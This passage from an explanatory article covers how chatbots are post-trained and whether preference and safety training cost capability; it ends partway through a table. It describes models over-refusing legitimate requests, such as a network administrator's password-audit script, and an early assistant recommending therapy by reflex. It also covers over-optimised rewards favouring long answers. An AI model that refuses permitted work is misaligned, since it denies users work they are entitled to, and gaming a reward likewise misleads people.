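# Preference training, safety training and the productivity benefits of chatbots

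## What training turns a language model into a chatbot?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, neural networks that generate text by predicting what comes next. Developers train them in two main stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. The result is called a base model. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions, give the kind of answer people prefer, and refuse or carefully handle requests that could do harm. Some developers also use filters alongside the finished model.

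People often call all of post-training "alignment" or "safety training", which makes it hard to assess what the training is worth. If a chatbot saves a worker an hour a day, that is partly because of post-training, but it is much less obvious that teaching the model to refuse requests contributed. The kinds of training need to be separated before there can be a clear answer to whether safety training makes a model less capable, or whether the economic benefits of chatbots depend on it.

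### What a base model does with a question

The only aim of pre-training is to make a network better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that really came next. Formally, training minimises the average of −log π(next token | preceding text), where π stands for the model's probabilities. This produces a good statistical copy of written language, but the formula takes no account of the user, who wants a task done. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an "objective mismatch".

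*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and an instruction-tuned model might respond when asked for the capital of France. The base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because a list of similar questions is a plausible piece of text. The instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris, though both models may have learned exactly the same fact. Lambert also shows a large base model from Meta finishing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gives the right name, then continues with unrelated scraps of web text.

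A skilled user can get good work out of a base model by writing the prompt as the start of a document. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) suggests opening with "This is a 1000 word essay on..." instead of asking for an essay. The prompt can also include worked examples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) puts three question-and-answer pairs before each test question because base models do not reliably follow a bare instruction. Finding a good opening takes effort. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that two of them competed, with an hour each, to find the text that best got OpenAI's base model GPT-3 to follow instructions. A base model's failure to answer a plain question is therefore weak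 evidence about what it can do.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is further training on example requests paired with good answers. The network still predicts the next token, and training still minimises the same loss. Special markers in each example show where the user's words end and the assistant's begin. The loss usually counts only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to write replies rather than questions. After enough examples, a reply becomes the most probable continuation of the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

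For InstructGPT, the first widely used example of the whole procedure, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage, and about 40 contractors wrote answers for the model to imitate. Lambert puts the present figure at around a million prompts and says synthetic data has replaced most of the human writing. Developers can teach refusals in the same way, for example by pairing a question about building a dirty bomb with a polite "no". The same technique can therefore train a model to be helpful or safe, depending on the examples.

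Training a model to imitate good summaries has a limit, because the examples don't include an explanation of what makes them good, and for many requests nobody could write one. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a user who wants something funny. A criterion for humour is hard to define, but most people can say which of two jokes they prefer.

### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

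Preference training is further training on judgements of which answers are better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the instruction-tuned model first writes several answers to one prompt and people rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

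A reward model is a second network that learns to predict these choices. Developers commonly make it from a copy of the instruction-tuned model, replacing the last layer, which gives probabilities for tokens, with one that gives a single number. Call that number r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

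$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

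over all the pairs, where y_w is the answer people chose and y_l the one they rejected. If the chosen answer already leads by two points, the loss is about 0.13 and little needs to change. If it trails by two points, the loss is about 2.13 and training pushes the scores hard in the other direction.

The predictions depend only on the difference between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would change no prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. A high score means that labellers like these would probably have picked the answer, not that the answer is true. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

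### The RLHF objective

With a reward model in hand, training runs in a loop. The chatbot-to-be takes a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The aim of the loop is to find the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

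Here x is a prompt from the training set D, and y is an answer that the model in training, π, writes to it. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over prompts and answers, so the first term is the expected reward. The starting model, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers written by π, and it equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The developer chooses the number β, which sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref.

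Training penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point because the reward model only approximates human judgement and is fitted to a limited set of comparisons. Unrestrained optimisation of the reward model's score would produce answers that score well for bad reasons, a common one being great length. Lambert calls this over-optimisation. The penalty keeps the language model near text for which the scores are more likely to be reliable.

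*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to this objective. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, with rewards of 1 and 0. With β at 5, the probability of the better answer rises from 50% to about 55%. With β at 1 it reaches 73%, and with β at 0.2 more than 99%. In this ideal form, RLHF reweights answers that the starting model could already produce, so an answer that model was very unlikely to give would need a very large reward to become common.

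Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the solution to express an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two answers, so substituting the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that trains the chatbot directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement-learning loop.

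Lambert describes a further stage in current recipes, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward depends on a check, such as whether a sum is correct, rather than on anyone's preference. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, uses roughly a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and then about ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. Some developers now train a set of specialist models and distil them into one. Comparing a base model with a modern chatbot therefore measures the combined effect of all this training, not just the effect of RLHF.

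Researchers also disagree about what post-training adds. On the "elicitation" view, it mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pre-training. Lambert rejects the stronger claim that alignment teaches only style and format. He expects the elicitation view to hold better for light post-training recipes than for those of leading developers, who use far more computing power for reinforcement learning than they once did.

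### Helpfulness training, safety fine-tuning and safety classifiers

Training for helpfulness is the instruction tuning and preference training that make answers serve the request. Safety fine-tuning uses the same methods and changes the same weights, but its example answers include refusals and its comparisons favor the careful answer. A safety classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes the ones it flags. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a design in which one classifier checks what goes into the chatbot, another checks what comes out, and both learn from a written set of rules.

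Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, as when a user asks for something dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, and told labellers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. InstructGPT's RLHF was therefore largely helpfulness training.

Developers treat these layers as separate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model and outside testers who work with versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards around them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also lists refusals trained into the model separately from system-level classifiers.

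An imaginary request shows the difference. A network administrator types: "Write a script that checks our staff accounts for weak passwords."

| System | What she might receive |
|---|---|
| Base model | More text of the same sort, perhaps a second request, or a forum thread in which someone asks which operating system she runs |
| With helpfulness training | A working script and a short note on how to run it |
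| With safety fine-tuning as well | The same script, a question about whether she has authority over the accounts, or a refusal |
| With a safety classifier as well | Whatever the model wrote, if the classifier passes it; otherwise a notice that the system has blocked the request, or an answer from a weaker model |

Her request is legitimate, but an attacker might use nearly the same words. If the model refuses her harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, that is an over-refusal. A trained refusal and a classifier's block may look alike on her screen, but the developer has to fix them differently. Loosening a classifier doesn't change the model, whereas removing a trained refusal usually takes more training or another version of the model.

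### Capability, helpfulness and productivity

Capability is what a model can do when someone draws its ability out well. Researchers usually measure it as accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. For a base model, a fair measurement includes the worked examples it needs to answer at all. Helpfulness is how well a model's answers serve the request, and researchers usually measure it with people's ratings. However, Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labellers had not written the prompts and could misread what the user wanted. Productivity is a worker's output per unit of time, adjusted for quality. Researchers can't measure it by testing the model alone, because it depends on a person doing a job with the model.

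Capability, helpfulness as people rate it, and productivity can move in different directions. For example, an analyst who writes briefs with a chatbot's help might spend 50 minutes drafting each one and 10 minutes checking it, so she finishes eight in an eight-hour day. Her firm then switches to a more capable model, which scores two points higher on a standard test. Her colleagues rate its answers as more helpful because they are fuller and better written. But the answers are three times as long and their mistakes are harder to spot, so checking each brief now takes 30 minutes. She finishes six briefs of the same quality a day, a fall in productivity of a quarter.

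A model trained towards what raters like can become more helpful while its test accuracy stays the same or drops. Türkoğlu (2026) therefore advises readers of *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, to check factual accuracy separately from whether an answer sounds helpful.

### Why the answer depends on the layer

People who ask whether the benefits of chatbots depend on safety fine-tuning may mean all of post-training. In that case they are mostly asking about helpfulness training, and it is easy to argue that the benefits do depend on it, at least for the many workers who would never learn to phrase a request as an unfinished document. But this doesn't show that they depend on training the model to refuse requests, because a developer could carry out every step of instruction tuning and RLHF without including any refusals in the data.

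Safety fine-tuning in the narrow sense could affect a worker's output less directly. Workers may seldom encounter refusals, because most office requests look nothing like a request for a weapon. But the training changes the same weights that hold the model's other abilities, so it could change the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks. Measuring this effect requires two versions of a model that differ only in safety fine-tuning, such as a helpful-only version and its safety-trained counterpart. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot would not isolate the effect, because helpfulness training would have a much larger one. Safety fine-tuning could also matter commercially, since an employer might decline to buy a chatbot that gives abusive or dangerous answers to staff and customers. The benefits would then depend on safety fine-tuning even if it improved none of the answers that workers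 use.

Classifiers do not change the model's weights, so they cannot make the model itself less capable. They can withhold or delay answers, and OpenAI warns that its extra checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. But access to a model can depend on them. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the general public with stricter safeguards and limits direct access to Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, to vetted users. Under that policy, ordinary customers lose some answers to the classifiers but would not have the model at all without them.

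## Does preference training lower what a model can do?

Preference training can lower a model's scores on some tasks, but in the before-and-after comparisons that developers have published, large models lose little or nothing on average. Small models lose more. Most of this evidence dates from 2022 and 2023, and much of it comes from the companies that trained the models.

Researchers call a loss of capability from preference training an alignment tax. Broadly, the term covers any capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended. Researchers usually measure it more narrowly, as a benchmark score before training minus the score after it, so a negative tax is a gain. The result depends on which model is used for the "before" score, because a comparison with the base model includes the effects of all post-training, while a comparison with the instruction-tuned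 model includes only those of the preference training that followed.

Ouyang and colleagues argue that if training a model to behave well makes it much less capable, people who need the lost capability have an incentive to use a model without that training.

### InstructGPT's gains and losses

OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT provided early evidence for both sides of the argument. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable weights of the network. Labellers preferred the smallest version's answers to those of the base model GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many. The prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training.

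With both models at 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's 85% of the time, with a margin of error of three points. When the researchers put worked examples of following instructions before each request to GPT-3, InstructGPT's share fell to 71%. The better prompt therefore removed 14 of the 35 points by which InstructGPT had exceeded an even split.

People's preferences measure helpfulness, but InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3 on some tests of accuracy. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though the smallest version did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

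After plain RLHF, scores fell on older public benchmarks: SQuAD (questions about a passage of text), DROP (reading questions that also require arithmetic), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene) and French-to-English translation. These tasks differ from most of what the training rewarded. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%. A network trained on one mix of tasks can lose some skill at others, which researchers call forgetting.

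Ouyang and colleagues reduced the losses by mixing some of the original pre-training back into RLHF. The combined objective adds a third term to the reward and the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here z is a piece of text from the pre-training data, and γ sets the weight on predicting it well. The model therefore learns to write answers that people like while still training on ordinary text. This reduced the drops in performance on every benchmark where they had appeared. The model then scored above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but still below it on DROP, SQuAD 2.0 and translation. Labellers liked its answers about as much as before.

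Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, worked less well. It cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores, probably because the KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to the RLHF prompts, while the pre-training term trains skills that those prompts rarely require.

### Losses in small models, gains in larger ones

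Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), on models of various sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. They trained for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and did not mix in pre-training text. They averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, including tests of school science, general knowledge and common sense.

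"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports that smaller models lost accuracy on a wide range of tests after RLHF. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a test of recalling facts, when the prompt contained only the question (zero-shot). When the prompt also included worked examples (few-shot), they scored the same as the base models.

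The larger models' advantage from RLHF disappeared when both models saw worked examples. If RLHF had taught the larger models new facts or better reasoning, the advantage should have remained. RLHF probably helped in much the same way as the examples, by making clear what kind of answer the test required.

Bai and colleagues found a similar benefit in programming. They took models with extra training on Python code and gave them RLHF on ordinary conversations. The models then scored higher on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The researchers presume this is because the models had become better at following instructions in general.

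Bai and colleagues also warn that experiments on small models alone could mislead. Other researchers had observed that larger networks forget less when trained on something new, and Bai and colleagues expect that this helps to explain their result. Their paper claims "essentially no cost to performance" for large models. The evidence supports that claim for the average over these benchmarks, but the models could still have lost a skill that none of the seven tests covers.

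### GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4, then a frontier model, before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concludes that post-training did not substantially alter the base model's capability.

Scores on single exams moved much more than the average:

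| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Base model | After RLHF | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% | +13.4 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% | +11.6 |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5.0 |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% | −5.2 |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% | −6.3 |
| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% | −6.8 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% | −8.9 |

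An average near zero can therefore include real losses in some subjects and real gains in others. For a developer whose customers mostly need calculus, a better chemistry score would not make up for a worse calculus score.

However, the changes on single exams are uncertain. The chemistry olympiad paper has 60 questions, so a rise of 11.6 points is seven more correct answers. If a model has a 57% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would typically move its score by about six points in either direction. Mathematics scores rose on the GRE but fell on the SAT and in calculus, so there is no clear pattern by subject either. The table is too noisy to show that RLHF damaged one skill and improved another.

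The format of the test also limits what the average can show. OpenAI's multiple-choice prompt contained several solved questions with explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. This gave the base model the help it needed to use its knowledge. That makes the test a good way to compare capability, but it doesn't show how the models respond to a user who types one plain question. OpenAI didn't compare the two models on written answers, because its method of collecting them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The average also leaves out calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

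### How the tax grows during training

The GPT-4 comparison covers only the model before and after preference training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked the loss of ability during training. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, because its pre-training data is public and it is small enough to train many times.

The researchers first instruction-tuned the model on shared chatbot conversations. For preference training they mainly used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the model trains on the highest-scoring answer. The improved model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats. During preference training, the researchers tested the model's common sense, reading comprehension and translation, and compared the scores with those of the instruction-tuned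 model. The tax they measured therefore excludes any gains or losses from instruction tuning.

As the reward rose, performance on reading comprehension and translation kept falling. Performance on common sense improved at first and then fell too. How much skill a model loses to a preference-training method therefore depends on how far the developer raises the reward, and the last gains in reward may harm skills that earlier gains did not.

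Lin and colleagues then looked for ways to keep more of the old skills at each level of reward. They tried stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights, restricting training to a small set of adjustments, and penalising differences between the new model's outputs and the old one's. Each method reduced the loss of skills but also lowered the reward somewhat.

The most effective simple method was to average the weights from before and after preference training. If θ₀ stands for all the weights of the instruction-tuned model and θ for those of the model after RLHF, the averaged model has the weights

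$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Suppose one weight was 0.40 before RLHF and 0.60 after it. With α at 0.5, the averaged model uses 0.50, and every other weight is averaged the same way. The averaged model needs no further training. Changing α between 0 and 1 produces a series of models ranging from the old one to the new one, and the developer can choose among them. For a given reward, these models kept more of the old skills than models produced by nearly all the other methods.

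Averaging also beat a version of InstructGPT's remedy, replaying pre-training text during RLHF, on two of the three groups of benchmarks. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pre-training text as RLHF data, but this was still only about 0.01% of the pre-training collection, which they think is why it protected so few skills. A company that replayed far more text might get a different result.

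A neural network is not a simple sum of its parts, so it isn't obvious why averaging two models' weights works. Lin and colleagues propose that the two models rely on partly different features, meaning patterns in the text that help with a task. Where the old and new tasks can use the same kinds of feature, the averaged model can draw on both sets, which are less likely to fail together than one set is to fail alone. The researchers prove a version of this for a highly simplified classifier. The proof doesn't cover a full language model, but it suggests that averaging should help most in the early layers, which handle basic properties of words that many tasks need.

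To check, they split the network's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging the earliest block improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They then gave each block its own mixing ratio, choosing the ratios that gave the highest reward for a fixed overall average.

Lin and colleagues applied this refined method to Zephyr-7B-β, a publicly available seven-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained with DPO. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. These improvements are small, but a gain on all the measures at once means that some of the original model's tax was not needed to achieve its win rate. They acknowledge that their method reduces the tax without eliminating it.

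### The elicitation problem

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the prompt didn't draw the ability out. Base models are especially prone to failing for the second reason, so every comparison that starts from a base model has to deal with this elicitation problem.

A model's benchmark score can rise sharply after post-training even if the model gets slightly worse at the task, because it attempts the task more often. Suppose a base model attempts the task it was given half the time and is right in 80% of those attempts, so it scores 40%. If the post-trained model attempts the task 98% of the time and is right in 75% of its attempts, it scores about 74%.

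Something like this may explain a result from Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*. They had language models operate simulated web pages, in tasks that ranged from clicking a button to using a command line. The model had to write each click or keystroke in a fixed format, and the attempt ended if the computer could not execute an action. The researchers compared GPT-3 with an instruction-tuned version and with a later model that had also gone through RLHF.

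The untuned model struggled. Kim and colleagues suggest that a lack of elaborate prompting may partly explain this, because they had seen GPT-3 do well enough at web-page code and reasoning. They had the model write a plan, criticise it, revise it and then put each action into the right form, which suits a model that already follows instructions. Format alone mattered a great deal, since removing the step that corrected the form of the RLHF model's actions cut its success rate on the simpler tasks by 60%.

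The untuned model's low score is informative for someone who wants a working assistant, because an ability that takes an expert hours to draw out is of little use to most workers. The score is much weaker evidence that training added the ability. A fair test of capability would give each model its best prompt, but nobody can be sure of having found it, so an untuned model's score is best read as a minimum for what it can do.

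Worked examples, which OpenAI's exam comparison used, reduce the problem. But it remains for long written answers and tasks with many steps, where a few examples may not convey everything the model should do.

### One try against many

Another way to separate ability from ease of use is to let each model try a problem several times. Researchers write pass@1 for the chance that a single try succeeds, and pass@k for the chance that at least one of k tries does. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

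$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves a programming problem in 5% of its tries, and preference training raises this to 60%. If each model gets 50 tries, the base model has about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once, and the trained model is almost certain to. The base model could already solve the problem, and training made it succeed much more often.

This is what one would expect from RLHF in its ideal form, which only reweights answers the starting model could already produce. With β at 0.3, a reward lead of one point raises a correct answer's probability from 5% to about 60%. But if the starting model writes the correct answer only once in a million tries, the same lead raises its chance to only about 28 in a million. Practical training can depart from this ideal, especially when it runs for many rounds and rewards the model for new answers it finds.

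An example from Ouyang and colleagues is consistent with this, though they did not present it as a measurement of pass@k. They asked GPT-3 what a particular list was for in a short computer program. GPT-3 answered the question about half the time, so five tries would contain at least one real answer 97% of the time. In the sample they printed, it wrote four multiple-choice options instead of answering. InstructGPT answered such questions more reliably, although the answer they printed was not quite correct.

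Training can also raise the share of problems a model solves on a single try (pass@1) while lowering the share it solves at least once in k tries (pass@k). For example, a base model might solve one problem in 20% of its tries and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of its tries but never solves the second, because it now always uses a method that doesn't work there. Its average on a single try rises from 11% to 45%. With 100 tries at each problem, its average falls from about 93% to 50%, so by this measure training has removed an ability.

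Pass@1 matters more to an office worker who reads one answer, while pass@k matters more to a programmer with automatic tests, who can generate a hundred solutions and keep one that works. Pass@k is useless for some benchmarks. Ten random guesses at a four-option question have a 94% chance of including the right answer, so a high pass@k would not be evidence of ability.

### Newer open models

Developers of open models often publish the base version alongside the tuned one, so outsiders can compare the two. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions of Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B. It tested how closely each model's answers matched statistics about the US population, such as how the rate of diabetes varies with age and income. A score of 0 meant that the model did no better than a simple uninformed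 guess, and 100 meant that its figures were statistically indistinguishable from the survey data.

In every pair, the tuned model scored at least as well overall as the base model. Tuning raised scores from zero on some of the 94 tasks. It also lowered scores on some tasks, including several for DeepSeek and Gemma 3, but this was less common.

These results are consistent with preference training causing little or no loss, but they are weak evidence about capability in general. The benchmark tests one narrow kind of knowledge, and all the models did badly. The best open models averaged 17 or 33 points out of 100, depending on how the researchers posed the question. A base model that scores zero cannot score lower after preference training. The models also answered without worked examples, so some of the gains may come from better handling of the question format.

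Some of the tuned models had only instruction tuning, while others also had preference training. Plečko and colleagues did not test the stages separately.

### A geometric theory of the tax

Researchers have mostly measured the alignment tax by testing a model before and after training. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, March 2026), a theoretical paper, proposes a way to predict it in advance. The theory starts from the lists of numbers that a network computes inside each layer as it processes text. Each list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. The theory assumes that properties such as "this request is unsafe" correspond to directions in that space, which has some experimental support.

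Let φ be the angle between the direction for safety and the direction for some capability. Training shifts the model's internal state by a limited distance B, which plays the role of the KL penalty. If the capability changes by ΔC, the largest possible gain in safety is

$$\Delta S = \Delta C\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi\,\sqrt{B^2-\Delta C^2}$$

The formula is easiest to interpret when the developer allows no change in the capability, so that ΔC is zero and the formula reduces to B sin φ. If the two directions are at right angles, the developer can use the whole distance B for safety. At 60 degrees about 87% of that gain is available, and at 30 degrees only half. Young defines the tax rate for a single capability as cos²φ, which is 0 at a right angle, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0.75 at 30 degrees.

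This rate can't predict losses by itself, because squaring the cosine removes its sign. A high tax rate means that safety and the capability are linked, but a developer would still need the sign to know whether to expect a loss or a gain. Under the paper's own definitions, a step towards safety raises the capability by the same amount if the two directions coincide, and lowers it if they oppose each other. Yet Young describes coinciding directions as an unavoidable trade-off.

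Young makes four predictions:

- Measurements of the angles before training should show which tasks will suffer most.
- Some overlaps between directions exist only because a small network has to fit many features into limited space, and these should shrink as models get wider. Arithmetic and translation should belong to this group. Persuasive writing and chemistry should keep a tax at any size, because the harmful and legitimate uses need the same knowledge.
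- Giving each block of layers its own averaging ratio, as Lin and colleagues did, should help most where the angles differ between layers.
- Holding a capability fixed should sometimes make it easier to improve helpfulness and harmlessness together, if the two would otherwise pull that capability in opposite directions.

The paper reports no experiments on any of these predictions. It does show that the theory is consistent with several earlier results, including the success of weight averaging, but Young says that this is not evidence for it, because many other theories in which the trade-off varies from complete to absent would fit those results too. The same caution applies to Bai and colleagues' finding that the losses disappear in larger models. The second prediction would suggest this pattern, but it would also appear if larger networks simply forget less.

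### What outsiders can learn about closed models

The public can study the most capable commercial models only through what their developers release. Plečko and colleagues could test OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini only as finished products, so they could not say what post-training had changed. Open models can pose the same problem. Microsoft withheld the base version of Phi-4 over safety concerns, so the researchers could not test it.

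GPT-4's exam scores date from 2023 but are still unusually direct evidence about a closed frontier model. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, data or training details, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison or tell which part of the training changed a given score.

The result may not carry over to current models. Their training often includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which could raise capability by more than preference training lowers it. A finished chatbot might then perform much better than its base model even if preference training had made it less capable. To measure that loss, a developer would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in the preference stage and test each with prompts that suit it. The "helpful-only" models that some companies keep for internal tests would not work as the version without preference training,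 because they have had preference training for helpfulness.

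## Does training a model to be harmless make it less able?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it much worse at reasoning. In one 2025 experiment, ten minutes of safety fine-tuning roughly halved a model's average score on three reasoning tests. Other researchers have since taught similar models to refuse with little or no measurable loss, so the effect depends heavily on the training method. Almost all of this evidence comes from fairly small open models, and it may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

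### Why one reward can pull two ways

Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons to train the reward model for their 2022 assistant. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the assistant for help with a task and picked the more helpful of two answers. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke it into bad behaviour, such as planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer, which counted as the worse one in training.

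A reward model trained on only one set did much worse on the other than guessing, which would match people's choices half the time. It must therefore have learned a preference that is wrong for the other kind of request. This makes sense because a full, specific answer is usually the better reply to a question about cooking but the worse one to a question about robbing a bank.

RLHF needs a single score for each answer, so the developer has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose the score is helpfulness plus λ times harmlessness, and a nurse asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous. A full answer gets 3 for helpfulness but −1 for harmlessness, because the question resembles one about suicide. A refusal gets 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. The full answer wins by 2 to 1 if λ is 1, but loses by 2 to 1 if λ is 2. If the reward model could distinguish the nurse's question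 from one about suicide, it would give both answers 1 for harmlessness, and the full answer would win for any λ. Part of the conflict therefore comes from failing to tell legitimate requests from harmful ones.

Larger reward models seem to be better at learning to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on the helpfulness data fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They also found that the conflict between the two goals was unusual. For example, adding comparisons of summaries to the training data did not make large reward models worse at judging either summaries or conversations.

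Refusing is also easier to learn than helping. A reply like "I can't answer that" scores well on almost any provocative prompt, while a useful answer takes skill. Some early versions of the assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The harmlessness data made this worse because crowdworkers had picked the most harmful answers, which gave the model few examples of a good response to a bad request. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF partly solved the problem.

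Another approach is to train for helpfulness and harmlessness separately and then combine the results. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained one copy of a model to be helpful and another to be unhelpful, then subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's. They did the same for harmlessness and added both differences to the starting model, with an adjustable multiplier on each. On three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, GPT-4o rated the combined model's answers as more helpful than those of four other methods. In every case, though, one of those methods produced a more harmless model, so separate training didn't remove the trade-off. It did let the developer adjust the balance without retraining.

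### Measuring the safety tax

These results concern ratings of answers, not capability. Researchers use "safety tax" for a loss of ability, usually in reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

$$T = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

where J is the average score on harmless reasoning tasks, θ₀ stands for the weights before safety fine-tuning, and θ for the weights afterwards. A fall from 60 to 52 is a tax of 8, and a rise to 62 is a tax of zero. Because this formula ignores gains, averaging it over several noisy tests would show a tax even where there was no real loss. The plain difference in scores is a better guide.

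*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause. This definition assumes that the loss occurs, which experiments are supposed to test.

The name comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Its main model, s1.1-32B, is a 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model that had gone through this extra training. It had become much better at reasoning and much more willing to answer harmful questions.

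To restore the model's safety, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights in five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer responses. They compared two sets of examples, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. Every response in DirectRefusal is a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while the responses in SafeChain contain long chains of thought written by another reasoning model.

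| Model | AIME 2024 (contest maths) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
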